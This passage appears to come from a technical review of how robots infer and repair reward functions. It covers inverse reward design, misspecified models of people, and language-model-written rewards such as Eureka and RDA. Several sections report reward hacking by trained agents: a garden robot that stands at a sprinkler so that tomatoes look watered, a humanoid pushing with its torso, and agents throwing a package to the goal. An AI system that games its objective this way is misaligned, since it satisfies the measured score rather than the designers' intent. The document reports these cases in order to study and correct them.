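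In simulated 12-by-12 grids, active IRD with a single environment came close to the best possible performance after about 50 questions but never reached it. With ten environments in each batch, the new method found the true reward after one question, although that question required ten answers. Liampas also tried asking for a single answer that covered the whole batch, but the posterior then did not converge on one reward.

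In another experiment, two new features appeared with each batch. The robot learned all the weights after about 40 answers, compared with 30 or fewer when every feature was present from the start. This result is encouraging for open worlds, but the robot's reward function already included the new features, with their values at zero until they appeared. Learning would be harder for a robot that had no way to measure a new hazard.

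The simulated robot also showed what Liampas calls blindness to success. While it was unsure of the reward, it preferred safe squares near the start and earned much less than it could have. The problem nearly disappeared once the robot had learned the reward, but by then a robot that maximised the average performed just as well.

### Asking about what the teaching missed

With more recent methods, the robot tells the person what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. They may not care how close the cup gets to the laptop, or they may have been too focused on the cup to think about the distance.

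The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Some features naturally vary more than others, so it simulates robots that do and don't try to control each feature, and compares the person's demonstrations with both. It then tells the person which features it is unsure about, such as the distance to a laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that take them into account. If the distance still varies, the person probably doesn't care about it. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, these explanations helped the robot recover the intended reward more accurately than extra demonstrations without guidance.

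New demonstrations are still hard for someone who struggled with the first ones. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers instead have the person compare two trajectories. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person controlled consistently, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights close to zero. It uses a language model to identify the irrelevant features, so a mistake there could make the robot ignore something important.

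Weak evidence may be misleading as well as incomplete, so discarding it helps. If the person happened to pass close to the laptop several times, a robot using an ordinary method might infer that they prefer to be near it, then use its first few questions to correct the error. In simulation, the new approach beat standard active preference learning by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the revised starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it most.

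These methods start from demonstrations or other teaching, but a designer who has written a reward could use a similar approach. Rob could tell Alice that none of her tests involved lava and ask about it directly, if the robot can recognise lava as something new.

### Repairing the written reward

A person can also correct a reward by judging the behaviour it produces. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and add a learned correction:

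repaired reward = written reward + correction

The process repeats four steps:

1. Train the robot on the current reward.
2. Show a person pairs of runs, one from this robot and one from a reference policy, such as an older controller.
3. Ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Adjust the correction to fit the answers, then return to step 1.

A preference between two runs leaves open where the written reward went wrong, because the robot could fit the answer by raising the reward for the better run or lowering it for the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering it, because reward hacking usually involves behaviour that the written reward scores too highly. They also discourage corrections where the written reward already agrees with the person. Both of these biases weaken over time, so the robot can still learn other kinds of correction.

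One test used a simulated garden where the robot has to water tomatoes. If the robot stands at a sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered, and the written reward counts them as watered. The other tests involved motorway traffic, insulin doses and pandemic restrictions. After the first round of questions, no rival method did significantly better on any task. In every task except traffic, the method significantly outperformed each rival at some point. One rival learned a reward from preferences alone, so the designer's faulty reward was still a useful starting point.

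Every preference came from a program that knew the true reward, and each result is an average of only three training runs. On the insulin task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse, so the repair had not removed every flaw.

Unlike IRD, this method produces a single reward and doesn't track uncertainty about it. It also relies on the faulty behaviour appearing in the runs the person sees.

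### Letting the robot choose the environment

Designers usually discover new environments by chance, often when the robot fails in one. In work by He and Dragan, the robot searches for informative environments and shows them to the designer before deployment. She revises her reward, the robot updates its posterior, and the process repeats.

They describe this as a second decision problem outside the robot's ordinary one:

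| Part | The car's driving problem | The outer problem |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds on the road | The environments the designer has seen, and the hidden true reward |
| Action | Steer or accelerate | Propose another environment |
| New information | Where the car is now | The designer's revised reward |
| Goal | A high total for this drive | High true reward after deployment |

The robot cannot solve the outer problem directly because it doesn't know which environments it will meet after deployment. He and Dragan have it try to identify the true reward instead, since a robot that knew this reward could plan well anywhere. It proposes the environment with the highest expected information gain:

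gain(M) = H(w now) − expected H(w after seeing the designer's reward for M)

Suppose Rob has Alice's first reward, so the three candidates have posteriors of 0.449, 0.449 and 0.102. Rob can ask her to design a reward for just one garden, either the earlier one with routes A and B or one with routes A and C, where C crosses lava. The expected information gain is about 0.19 bits for the first garden and 0.61 bits for the second. Nobody has told Rob that lava is dangerous, but it proposes the second garden because the likely candidates differ most in how they score lava.

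The calculation looks only one environment ahead and uses several approximations. The robot represents its posterior by 500 sampled rewards and considers 64 randomly chosen environments at a time. Planning with every reward in every environment means solving 32,000 planning problems. In the driving experiments, this took about four minutes per proposal because a fast simulator could plan many trajectories at once. Planning would take far longer if the robot had to learn each behaviour by trial and error.

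In those experiments, a simulated car had to move into the left lane of a three-lane motorway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed, comfort and distance from other cars. He and Dragan compared choosing environments by information gain with choosing them at random and with choosing the hardest ones, where the cars and cones were closest. With simulated designers, information gain led to significantly lower regret than either alternative. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road where the current reward made the car crash into one of the two other vehicles.

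They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. There was no true reward to measure regret against, so they counted violations of seven rules, such as hitting another car, leaving the road or accelerating too sharply. Information gain led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated the car's behaviour in each new environment, and their ratings suggested that information gain was better at finding situations where the current reward worked badly. In several of these, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the seven rules, so checking only for violations would have missed the problem.

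The method depends on a simulator that covers what the robot will meet after deployment. The simulator in the driving experiments did, since the other cars' starting positions came from a narrower range in deployment than in the environments the robot could propose. But the other cars always drove straight ahead at constant speed, so the robot could never show an expert how it would drive under its reward if another car swerved. A designer can add a feature when she notices one is missing, and the robot then reinterprets all her earlier rewards using the longer list of features. However, a proposed environment can prompt her to do this only if the simulator includes whatever she forgot.

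### Designing new environments

He and Dragan's robot chose from a random selection of environments. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more directed search to design an environment and two trajectories together. The robot draws varied rewards from its posterior and finds the best trajectory for each. It then looks for the most informative pair of trajectories to compare, and adjusts the environment to make the comparison even more informative. For example, a delivery robot might ask whether the person would prefer a grassy path to the road if the path were gravel instead.

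In one study, 25 people each answered six of these questions per task. The researchers told them which preference to express, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and checked how closely the learned reward matched it. For delivery routes, the median correlation with the intended reward was 0.78, compared with 0.57 when the robot used random trajectories in random environments. For carrying coffee, the medians were 0.97 and 0.75, but that difference was not statistically significant. Participants also found the designed questions easier to answer. The robot could vary only what the researchers had made adjustable, such as the positions of objects on a table or the surfaces of streets.

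Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a robot can gain by choosing environments for demonstrations. The robot first tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly asks for a demonstration in whichever would be most informative. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, they proved that the loss in any environment has, at most, two parts:

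loss ≤ a part that shrinks with more demonstrations + a part due to gaps in the available environments

The first part falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available. The second part is zero if the available environments reveal everything about the reward that matters in the new one. Otherwise, more demonstrations in the same environments cannot reduce it. For Rob, the first part would include uncertainty about grass, and the second would include uncertainty about lava if no available garden had any.

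In a test with 100 simulated mazes, actively choosing the maze for each demonstration worked as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The proof does not cover the version tested, because it skipped the initial round of trying every maze. This version often chose mazes where the goals were out of reach. The simulated expert wandered evenly around these mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach.

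Villin and colleagues also tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new, randomly generated worlds. When some of the ten training worlds were much more alike than others, actively choosing among them reduced the worst loss from 0.196 to 0.126. When the training worlds were evenly varied, the worst loss was only about 0.03 with either method. In these tests, the range of available worlds therefore mattered more than how the robot chose among them.

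## What if the robot's model of the person is wrong?

Extra evidence from a person helps a robot only if the robot interprets it correctly. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and inverse reward design (IRD) both assume that people choose from known options and tend to pick the better ones. But people have habits and blind spots, and their options often differ from the ones the robot assumes. A robot with the wrong model of a person can become more confident in the wrong reward as it gets more evidence.

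### Values or mistakes?

Suppose Alice always takes the dirt path. Rob assumes that she dislikes grass and that she chooses sensibly. But she might love grass and reliably pick the worst route, or have no preference and follow the dirt out of habit. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that no amount of observation can settle which explanation is right.

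They divide a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. The robot sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any reward at all, some planner would produce the policy the robot sees. Three simple explanations fit any behaviour:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Follows π whatever the reward is |
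| 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

If Rob knew how Alice chooses, watching her in more gardens could reduce its uncertainty about her reward. Without that knowledge, more watching doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same choices in every garden. And whatever policy Rob follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

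Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations. A simplicity prior measures an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and halves its probability for each extra bit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help. Any explanation that fits Alice's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so it cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The three explanations in the table add only a few lines to that program.

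A sensible explanation has to add much more information. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to include such details. If the sensible explanation needed 1,000 more bits than the explanation with no preferences, the prior would make it 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely. The prior also can't separate the sensible explanation from a reversed version, in which Alice wants the opposite and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants, because reversing both parts takes only two minus signs.

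Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the three simple explanations and the mirror image for any programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. In support, they note that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating values from biases.

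To get any further, the robot needs assumptions about people that it cannot learn by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. IRD makes such an assumption when it sets β above zero, because the reward itself does not show which sign is right. If Rob used β = −1, it would expect designers to write rewards that produce bad behaviour. Given Alice's original reward, it would then assign w₃, under which grass is no worse than dirt, a probability of 69 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

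Most people would agree that designers try to succeed, but assumptions about particular biases are harder to agree on. Evidence about how a person decides may help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet from a confident opponent. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. She acts the same way in both cases but bases her decision on different information. To use that difference to infer what she wants, a robot would have to know what is going on in her head and how to interpret it.

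### How much does a small error matter?

Even if people mostly choose well, no model will describe their choices exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the common IRL models are tolerable if the robot knows the person's policy exactly. They counted an error as tolerable if the inferred reward still has the same best policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

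| What the robot assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann model: better actions are exponentially more likely | Any, if the person's most frequent actions are the best ones | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy: the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

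The Boltzmann model is the most robust to such errors. If Rob only has to find the best policy, Alice can make all sorts of mistakes, as long as she takes the best action more often than any other in each situation. A wrong β is harmless in this analysis because doubling it halves the inferred rewards. But a wrong β can still mislead a robot that has seen only a few choices and has a fixed list of candidates, as Rob has.

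None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of how the environment responds to actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the possible error on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. If the discount factor or the description of the environment is even slightly wrong, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

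Potential-based bonuses show how a tiny error can have such a large effect. Suppose Rob assumes a discount factor of 0.991, but the true one is 0.990. Rob cannot tell whether Alice's reward includes a potential-based bonus calculated with 0.991, because in Rob's model the bonus would not affect her behaviour. With the true factor, part of the bonus does not cancel. If a flower bed has a potential of 1,000,000, the leftover part is (0.991 − 0.990) × 1,000,000, or 1,000 points for every step into the flower bed.

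This problem arises only if the robot considers rewards with enormous hidden bonuses. Skalse and Abate suggest that a shorter list of candidates might avoid it, provided the list still includes the true reward. Rob's candidates have one weight for each kind of ground, so they can hardly include such bonuses.

They also proved that small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. Someone who barely prefers one route to another chooses almost at random, so a slight error in recording her choices can make her seem to prefer the other. If her preference really is that weak, the mistake may do her little harm.

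Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too found a bad worst case. Suppose a robot watches someone set a dial between 0 and 1 to learn whether she prefers low or high settings. She prefers low ones, but hugely overrates the settings in a range next to 1. The range is so narrow that the robot's model of her is almost perfect. But if her only demonstration falls inside it, the robot concludes that she prefers high settings. Hong and colleagues proved that a similar example exists for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations.

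The example is contrived, since the person's bias has to match the exact actions in the data. Under smoother conditions, they proved a limit on the average error:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ* is the list of true reward parameters and θ̃ is the list the robot infers. D, the error in the model, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, averaged over the situations she visits. The constant c measures how sharply the probabilities of her actions depend on the reward. Halving D halves the limit.

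The proof needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid that violates this condition, because moving up from the centre is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also derived upper limits on D for particular biases, but these can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 for the person and 0.99 for the model, the limit is 500. If the person always took the same action and the model predicted all five equally often, D would be only 1.6.

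The experiments are better evidence for optimism. In small grids, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too much about immediate rewards, and the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the robot's model of the person. Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a lunar-landing game, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. The robot's estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily as its model of a player moved from near-perfect play towards how these people really played.

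In each of these tests, the robot had to infer only one number, either the value of a goal or the position of a pad. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two rewards with very similar parameters can rank all policies in opposite orders. The two groups' results are compatible, because a better model of people helps when the robot has a few unknown weights and behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, but there is no such guarantee when the reward is very flexible.

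Modeling a bias is also often better than ignoring it. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that knew a simulated person's bias with robots that always assumed the Boltzmann model. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases did. For example, one simulated person looked only a few steps ahead. Suppose she goes to a nearby target worth 2 points because she cannot foresee reaching a distant one worth 10. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that the nearby target is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more. Researchers have built models for some known biases, including impatience and attitudes to risk. But Skalse and Abate think an error-free model will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

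### Options the person never had

The short-sighted person overlooked an option that the robot thought she had rejected. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, and never notices a cheaper packet containing more peanuts. A robot that thinks she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

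Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the person's real options compare with the robot's list of them, and by whether the best option on either list was really open to the person. They simulated 24 cases of each class, using four grids with lava and a goal. Regret here is the reward the robot loses by not having the correct list, so it is negative when the error helps.

| Class | Robot's list | Was the best option open to the person? | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret |
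|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits real options | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds false options | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds false options | No | Too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so many of the errors did not affect how well the robot performed. The high mean for B3 comes partly from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In B3, the best option the person really had can be the worst one on the robot's list, so when she chooses it, the robot infers the opposite of what she wants.

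To see how, suppose Alice's true reward subtracts 1 for each step on dirt and 5 for each step on lava. A locked gate leaves her with only two routes, D and E. Rob does not know about the gate or about route E:

| Route | Steps on dirt | Steps on lava | True reward | Open to Alice? | On Rob's list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 2 | −14 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 4 | 3 | −19 | Yes | No |
| F | 3 | 1 | −8 | No | Yes |
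| G | 3 | 0 | −3 | No | Yes |

Alice takes D, which has less lava than E. Rob thinks she turned down two routes that were shorter and had less lava. Suppose Rob considers two equally likely candidates for her reward, the true one and its exact negative, with β = 1. If Rob had the correct list of routes, her choice would favour the true reward by about 150 to 1. With the wrong list, it favours the negative by about 60,000 to 1, so Rob will seek out long routes through lava.

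Freedman and colleagues recommend giving the robot a long list of options, which makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. In the example, adding E to Rob's list helps, but the odds still favour the wrong reward by about 400 to 1. To reach the right conclusion, Rob has to know about the gate, which it could learn by asking Alice whether she could have taken route G. The error is easier to spot when Alice does something that isn't on the list, because Rob then knows that the list is wrong and can switch to a safe default.

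Some errors cancel out on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either list, and swapping the robot's list with the person's always gives an equally likely case. Then every case in which the error hurts is matched by an equally likely case in which it helps by the same amount, so the expected regret is zero. This explains the symmetry between A1 and A2, but a person whose robot has the harmful version is still worse off.

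Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations, but the same kind of error can affect a written reward. Suppose Alice's software fixed the grass penalty at 3 and let her adjust only the weight for lava. She could have written w₁ or w₂ but not w₃, and either would have kept Rob on the dirt. Her choice gives no evidence about the grass penalty, so all three candidates should keep a probability of one third. If Rob thinks she could also have written w₃, it will reduce that candidate's probability to 0.10 without good reason.

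### When every candidate is wrong

The true reward may also be missing from the robot's candidates. Suppose Rob identifies ground only by its colour, and rain turns the brown dirt path into equally brown mud. Alice takes the dirt path on ten dry days and the grass on twelve wet ones. She is avoiding mud, but Rob's candidates contain only a weight for brown and a weight for green.

If Rob compares just w₁ and w₃ with β = 1, it assigns w₃ a probability of 98 per cent. Under w₃, grass is no worse than dirt, which is false on dry days. w₃ also predicts Alice's behaviour very badly. Her 22 choices would be about 1,900 times more likely if she had tossed a coin each day than they are under w₃. The posterior doesn't show this poor fit because it only compares the candidates with each other.

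A robot can notice the problem by estimating β instead of setting it in advance. If the person looks random under even the best candidate reward, the robot's model is probably missing something. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a fast version of this for people who correct a robot arm by pushing it. In its example, a woman pushes the arm sideways because it is too close to her. The robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people. Her push also lowers the arm slightly, so a robot that learns in the ordinary way concludes that she wants it closer to the table.

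The new method asks whether she could have caused the same change in height with less effort. If u is her push and u* is the gentlest push with the same effect on the known feature, the robot estimates

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of components in a push and ‖u‖² is the sum of their squares. Suppose a push has two components, and she pushes 6 units sideways and 2 down. Pushing 2 units straight down would have lowered the arm just as much. The effort is 36 + 4 = 40 compared with 4, so β̂ = 2/72, or about 0.03. If she had pushed 2 down and only 0.5 sideways, β̂ would have been 4.

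The robot uses β̂ and data from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew to estimate the probability that the push concerned a feature it knows about. The lower this probability, the less the robot changes its weights, down to almost no change.

Bobu and colleagues tested the estimate with 12 people, who pushed a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. Each push was meant to correct the arm's distance from the table or the person, or the angle of the cup. The researchers calculated what the robot would have inferred with different sets of features. The estimate, β̂, was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person meant to correct. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the others noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody intended.

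The robot cannot tell from a low β̂ whether it lacks a feature or the person is clumsy. The method can also fail to detect that a feature is missing. If the woman pushed the arm straight down to stop it blocking her lamp, the push would look like an efficient request to move closer to the table. Even when the robot detects a missing feature, it does not know what the feature is. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) stresses that the method reduces unintended learning but does not let the robot discover the behaviour the person wants.

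This check works less well for IRD. If Rob's candidates include every reward Alice could write, the reward she did write is always among them, and it explains her choice very well. Rob can notice a problem only if it has more evidence, such as a second reward or a demonstration, and no candidate explains all the evidence.

### Systematic errors and conflicting evidence

IRD assumes that designers sometimes make mistakes but rarely bad ones. This may not hold for designers who rate states one at a time, as most people did in the food-and-water study. Suppose a robot applied IRD with a high β to P25's reward, which favoured drinking forever, and used a layout with food and water in opposite corners as the training environment. The robot would conclude that P25 wanted the agent to go hungry. If several designers made the same mistake, their rewards would make the robot even more certain of this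 wrong conclusion.

The robot could instead assume that designers rate states, and treat P25's numbers as a ranking of how good each state is. That would be closer to what P25 meant, but the robot would then misinterpret designers who had thought about total reward.

Evidence from a second source may reveal a mistake by conflicting with the first, but the usual way of combining evidence can hide the conflict. Suppose Alice's written reward favours w₁ over w₃ by 99 to 1, while her driving favours w₃ over w₁ by 999 to 1. Multiplying the odds makes Rob 91 per cent sure of w₃. But such a strong conflict suggests that Rob has misunderstood at least one of the sources. If Rob cannot tell which, averaging the two sets of probabilities would be safer, and would leave w₁ and w₃ almost equally likely.

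In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) studied this problem for two conflicting rewards learned from different sources. Their method, multitask inverse reward design, considers a broader range of possible rewards when the sources conflict. This makes mistakes less harmful, but the robot also learns less when both sources are reliable. In a small test environment, the method and a variant of it balanced these two effects well compared with simpler alternatives. However, the method can't protect the robot from an error that both sources share.

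### Learning how people behave from data

A more ambitious reply is to stop writing models of people by hand. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues train a neural network on many tasks for which they already know the reward. For each task, the training data include examples of how people or simulated agents behaved and a set of states labelled with their rewards. Training repeats four steps:

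1. One part of the network reads several examples of behaviour and summarises the task as a list of numbers.
2. A second part uses this summary to predict the reward for each labelled state.
3. The program calculates the squared difference between the predicted and actual rewards.
4. It adjusts both parts of the network to reduce the difference.

The network doesn't need a formula for how people choose. If people in the training data always stop short of their target, it can learn to infer a target beyond where they stop. It can also learn from gestures, which indicate a goal without achieving it. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, the method makes the best predictions possible from the behaviour. It scored close to the maximum on an earlier test with biased behaviour. In simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations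 as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the labels provide information that behaviour alone cannot. But someone has to provide correct labels, which is easy for "reach this point" and hard for "bring tea without annoying anyone". One way to get them is to assign people a goal and record what they do. The guarantee holds only if behaviour after deployment follows the same patterns as in the training data, so the robot then has to assume that people pursue their own goals the way they pursued the assigned ones.

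An open world makes that assumption harder to satisfy. The labelled states also have to cover the situations the robot will reach, so a network trained only on grass and dirt would have no sound basis for predicting the reward for lava.

The same approach might work for written rewards. The training data would pair the rewards that designers wrote with the goals they were given, and the 30 rewards from the food-and-water study are a small example. With enough pairs, a robot could learn that people often give a positive number to a state that is only less bad than the others. It would then no longer treat the 0.3 that P25 gave to being hungry but not thirsty as a reason to stay at the water.

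## Do language and vision models make hand-written rewards unnecessary?

Language models have learned from human writing that people dislike spilled tea and broken vases, so nobody has to specify this by hand. Researchers have used this kind of knowledge to write reward code, to score a robot's progress from camera images and to infer what a demonstration was meant to achieve. These methods save the designer work, but they still need some way to determine what counts as success.

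### Reward code from a language model

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial and error that most designers do by hand. Their system gives the language model GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists its variables, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips. It then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as code.
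2. The system trains a simulated robot on each reward that runs without errors.
3. A fitness function scores the trained robots, and the system keeps the best reward.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward, its score and a record of how each term changed during training, then writes 16 new versions.

The record helps because a single score doesn't show which term went wrong. In one example, where a robot hand had to turn an object, GPT-4 adjusted the rotation term, rewrote the distance term and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

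Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each per task, so they tried up to 400 rewards to find one. Across 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, the selected reward outperformed the benchmark's expert-written reward on 83 per cent of tasks. The comparison somewhat favoured the generated rewards, because the fitness function used to select them in step 3 was also used to score the final results. However, the researchers used training settings that suited the human rewards.

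Eureka builds each round on the previous round's best reward and discards the others. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps every reward in a tree, where each branch records a series of revisions. To choose which reward to revise next, it combines the scores along each branch, a bonus for rarely tried branches, and the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce expert behaviour. The language model may then change a term, adjust the weights, borrow from successful rewards on other branches, draw on the branch's history or try something deliberately different.

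Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka on seven tasks, giving each system 80 attempts with the same language model, GPT-4o. They used a scale on which training directly on the fitness function scores 0 and the human-written reward scores 1. RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. However, much of this lead over human experts comes from one task involving a robot arm and a cabinet. The human-written reward did only slightly better than the fitness function on that task, and dividing by this small difference gives RF-Agent a score of nearly 11. Without the task, the averages fall to about 1.34 for RF-Agent and 1.19 for Eureka.

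The tree search helped more clearly on ten harder tasks with two robot hands, where each system used a smaller language model and had 512 attempts. On several tasks where the human-written rewards worked well, such as stacking blocks, Eureka's rewards reached less than half the human-written rewards' success rate, while RF-Agent's matched or slightly exceeded that rate.

### Who decides what counts as success?

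In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto posed the problem of finding a reward that produces high fitness. Eureka and RF-Agent both address this problem. The people who built the benchmarks supplied the fitness functions. Fitness was forward speed for a simulated ant, and a yes-or-no test of success for many hand tasks.

The designer of the tea robot has no such function. Suppose she writes one that counts deliveries but leaves out the vase. The language model might add a penalty for breaking the vase, because its training text reflects that people care about such things. But if a robot trained without the penalty delivers tea slightly faster, the search will keep the reward that lacks it. The language model also can't write the penalty if the simulator has no variable for the vase.

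Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fitness function with a written instruction and a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. Their system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several rewards, each with a term for every subtask. After training a robot on each reward, it shows videos of the results to GPT-5, which scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the reward code.

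In one task, a humanoid had to push a package with both hands. It leaned on the package with its torso instead, and the package still reached the goal, so checking only for success would have missed the problem. GPT-5 detected the weak hand contact and scored that subtask 0.5. The revised code multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact of whichever hand was pressing less, so the robot received no reward for pushing with its torso alone.

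Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. They gave Eureka the same language model, instructions and computing budget:

| Tasks | Reward | Follows the instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Tabletop | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Tabletop | Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Humanoid | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
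| Humanoid | Human-written | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Eureka's humanoids often succeeded in the wrong way, for example by throwing the package to the goal. In a separate test on two of the tasks, adding the video analysis of the robot raised the instruction-following score from 0.35 to 0.82, so most of the improvement came from that analysis.

Another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, scored instruction-following, and it may miss some of the same things GPT-5 misses. The researchers also wrote the humanoid instructions, and the one for the package told the robot to stand behind it and maintain contact. The results therefore show that RDA is better at enforcing stated requirements, but they provide little evidence about requirements that nobody thought to mention.

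Ma and colleagues, a different team from Eureka's, used Gran Turismo to test how much a person still contributes to reward design. They asked for an agent that would win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards and a filter selected five for training. A vision-language model then compared the trained agents in pairs, and one of the researchers commented on the best agent.

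All ten runs of this system produced agents that stayed within set limits for collisions and leaving the track, and three of these agents beat GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three agents stayed within the limits and only one beat GT Sophy. A few human comments per run made a large difference, even though the vision-language model's automatic comparisons were quite good. It agreed with people who knew the game on 74 per cent of pairs, and those people agreed with each other on 79 per cent. But the model also had detailed driving data, while the people had only video. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63 per cent.

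### Scoring progress from camera images

Reward code usually relies on a simulator that provides the exact position of every object. A physical robot has to work from camera images, and several recent systems use these images to estimate how much of a task the robot has completed.

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people. Annotators marked the key moments in successful runs. The researchers then gave each moment a progress value from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, with each marked stage adding the same amount.

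One approach trains a vision-language model to compare two moments in a task, given images of the start and the goal. The model predicts forward progress as a share of what remains, and a setback as a share of what the robot has already achieved. On a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, moving from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5, and slipping back from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as −0.25. This keeps the running estimate of progress between 0 and 1 however many predictions the system combines. To limit accumulated errors, the system averages this estimate with two others, one measured from the start and one from the goal.

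Tan and colleagues show that, when later rewards count for less, rewarding a robot for every increase in progress amounts to rewarding it for every moment it spends at high progress. Suppose a robot holds a plug just above a socket, at a progress of 0.9, and a failed attempt would reduce its progress to 0 for good. On a scale where permanent success is worth 1, waiting forever is worth 0.9, so the robot will try to insert the plug only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent.

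To avoid this, they use estimated progress as the potential in the potential-based shaping described earlier, and add a success term that is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The robot then no longer gains reward by waiting above the socket. On three physical tasks, robots trained this way succeeded 85 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for robots rewarded only for increases in progress, which tended to stall when the task was nearly finished.

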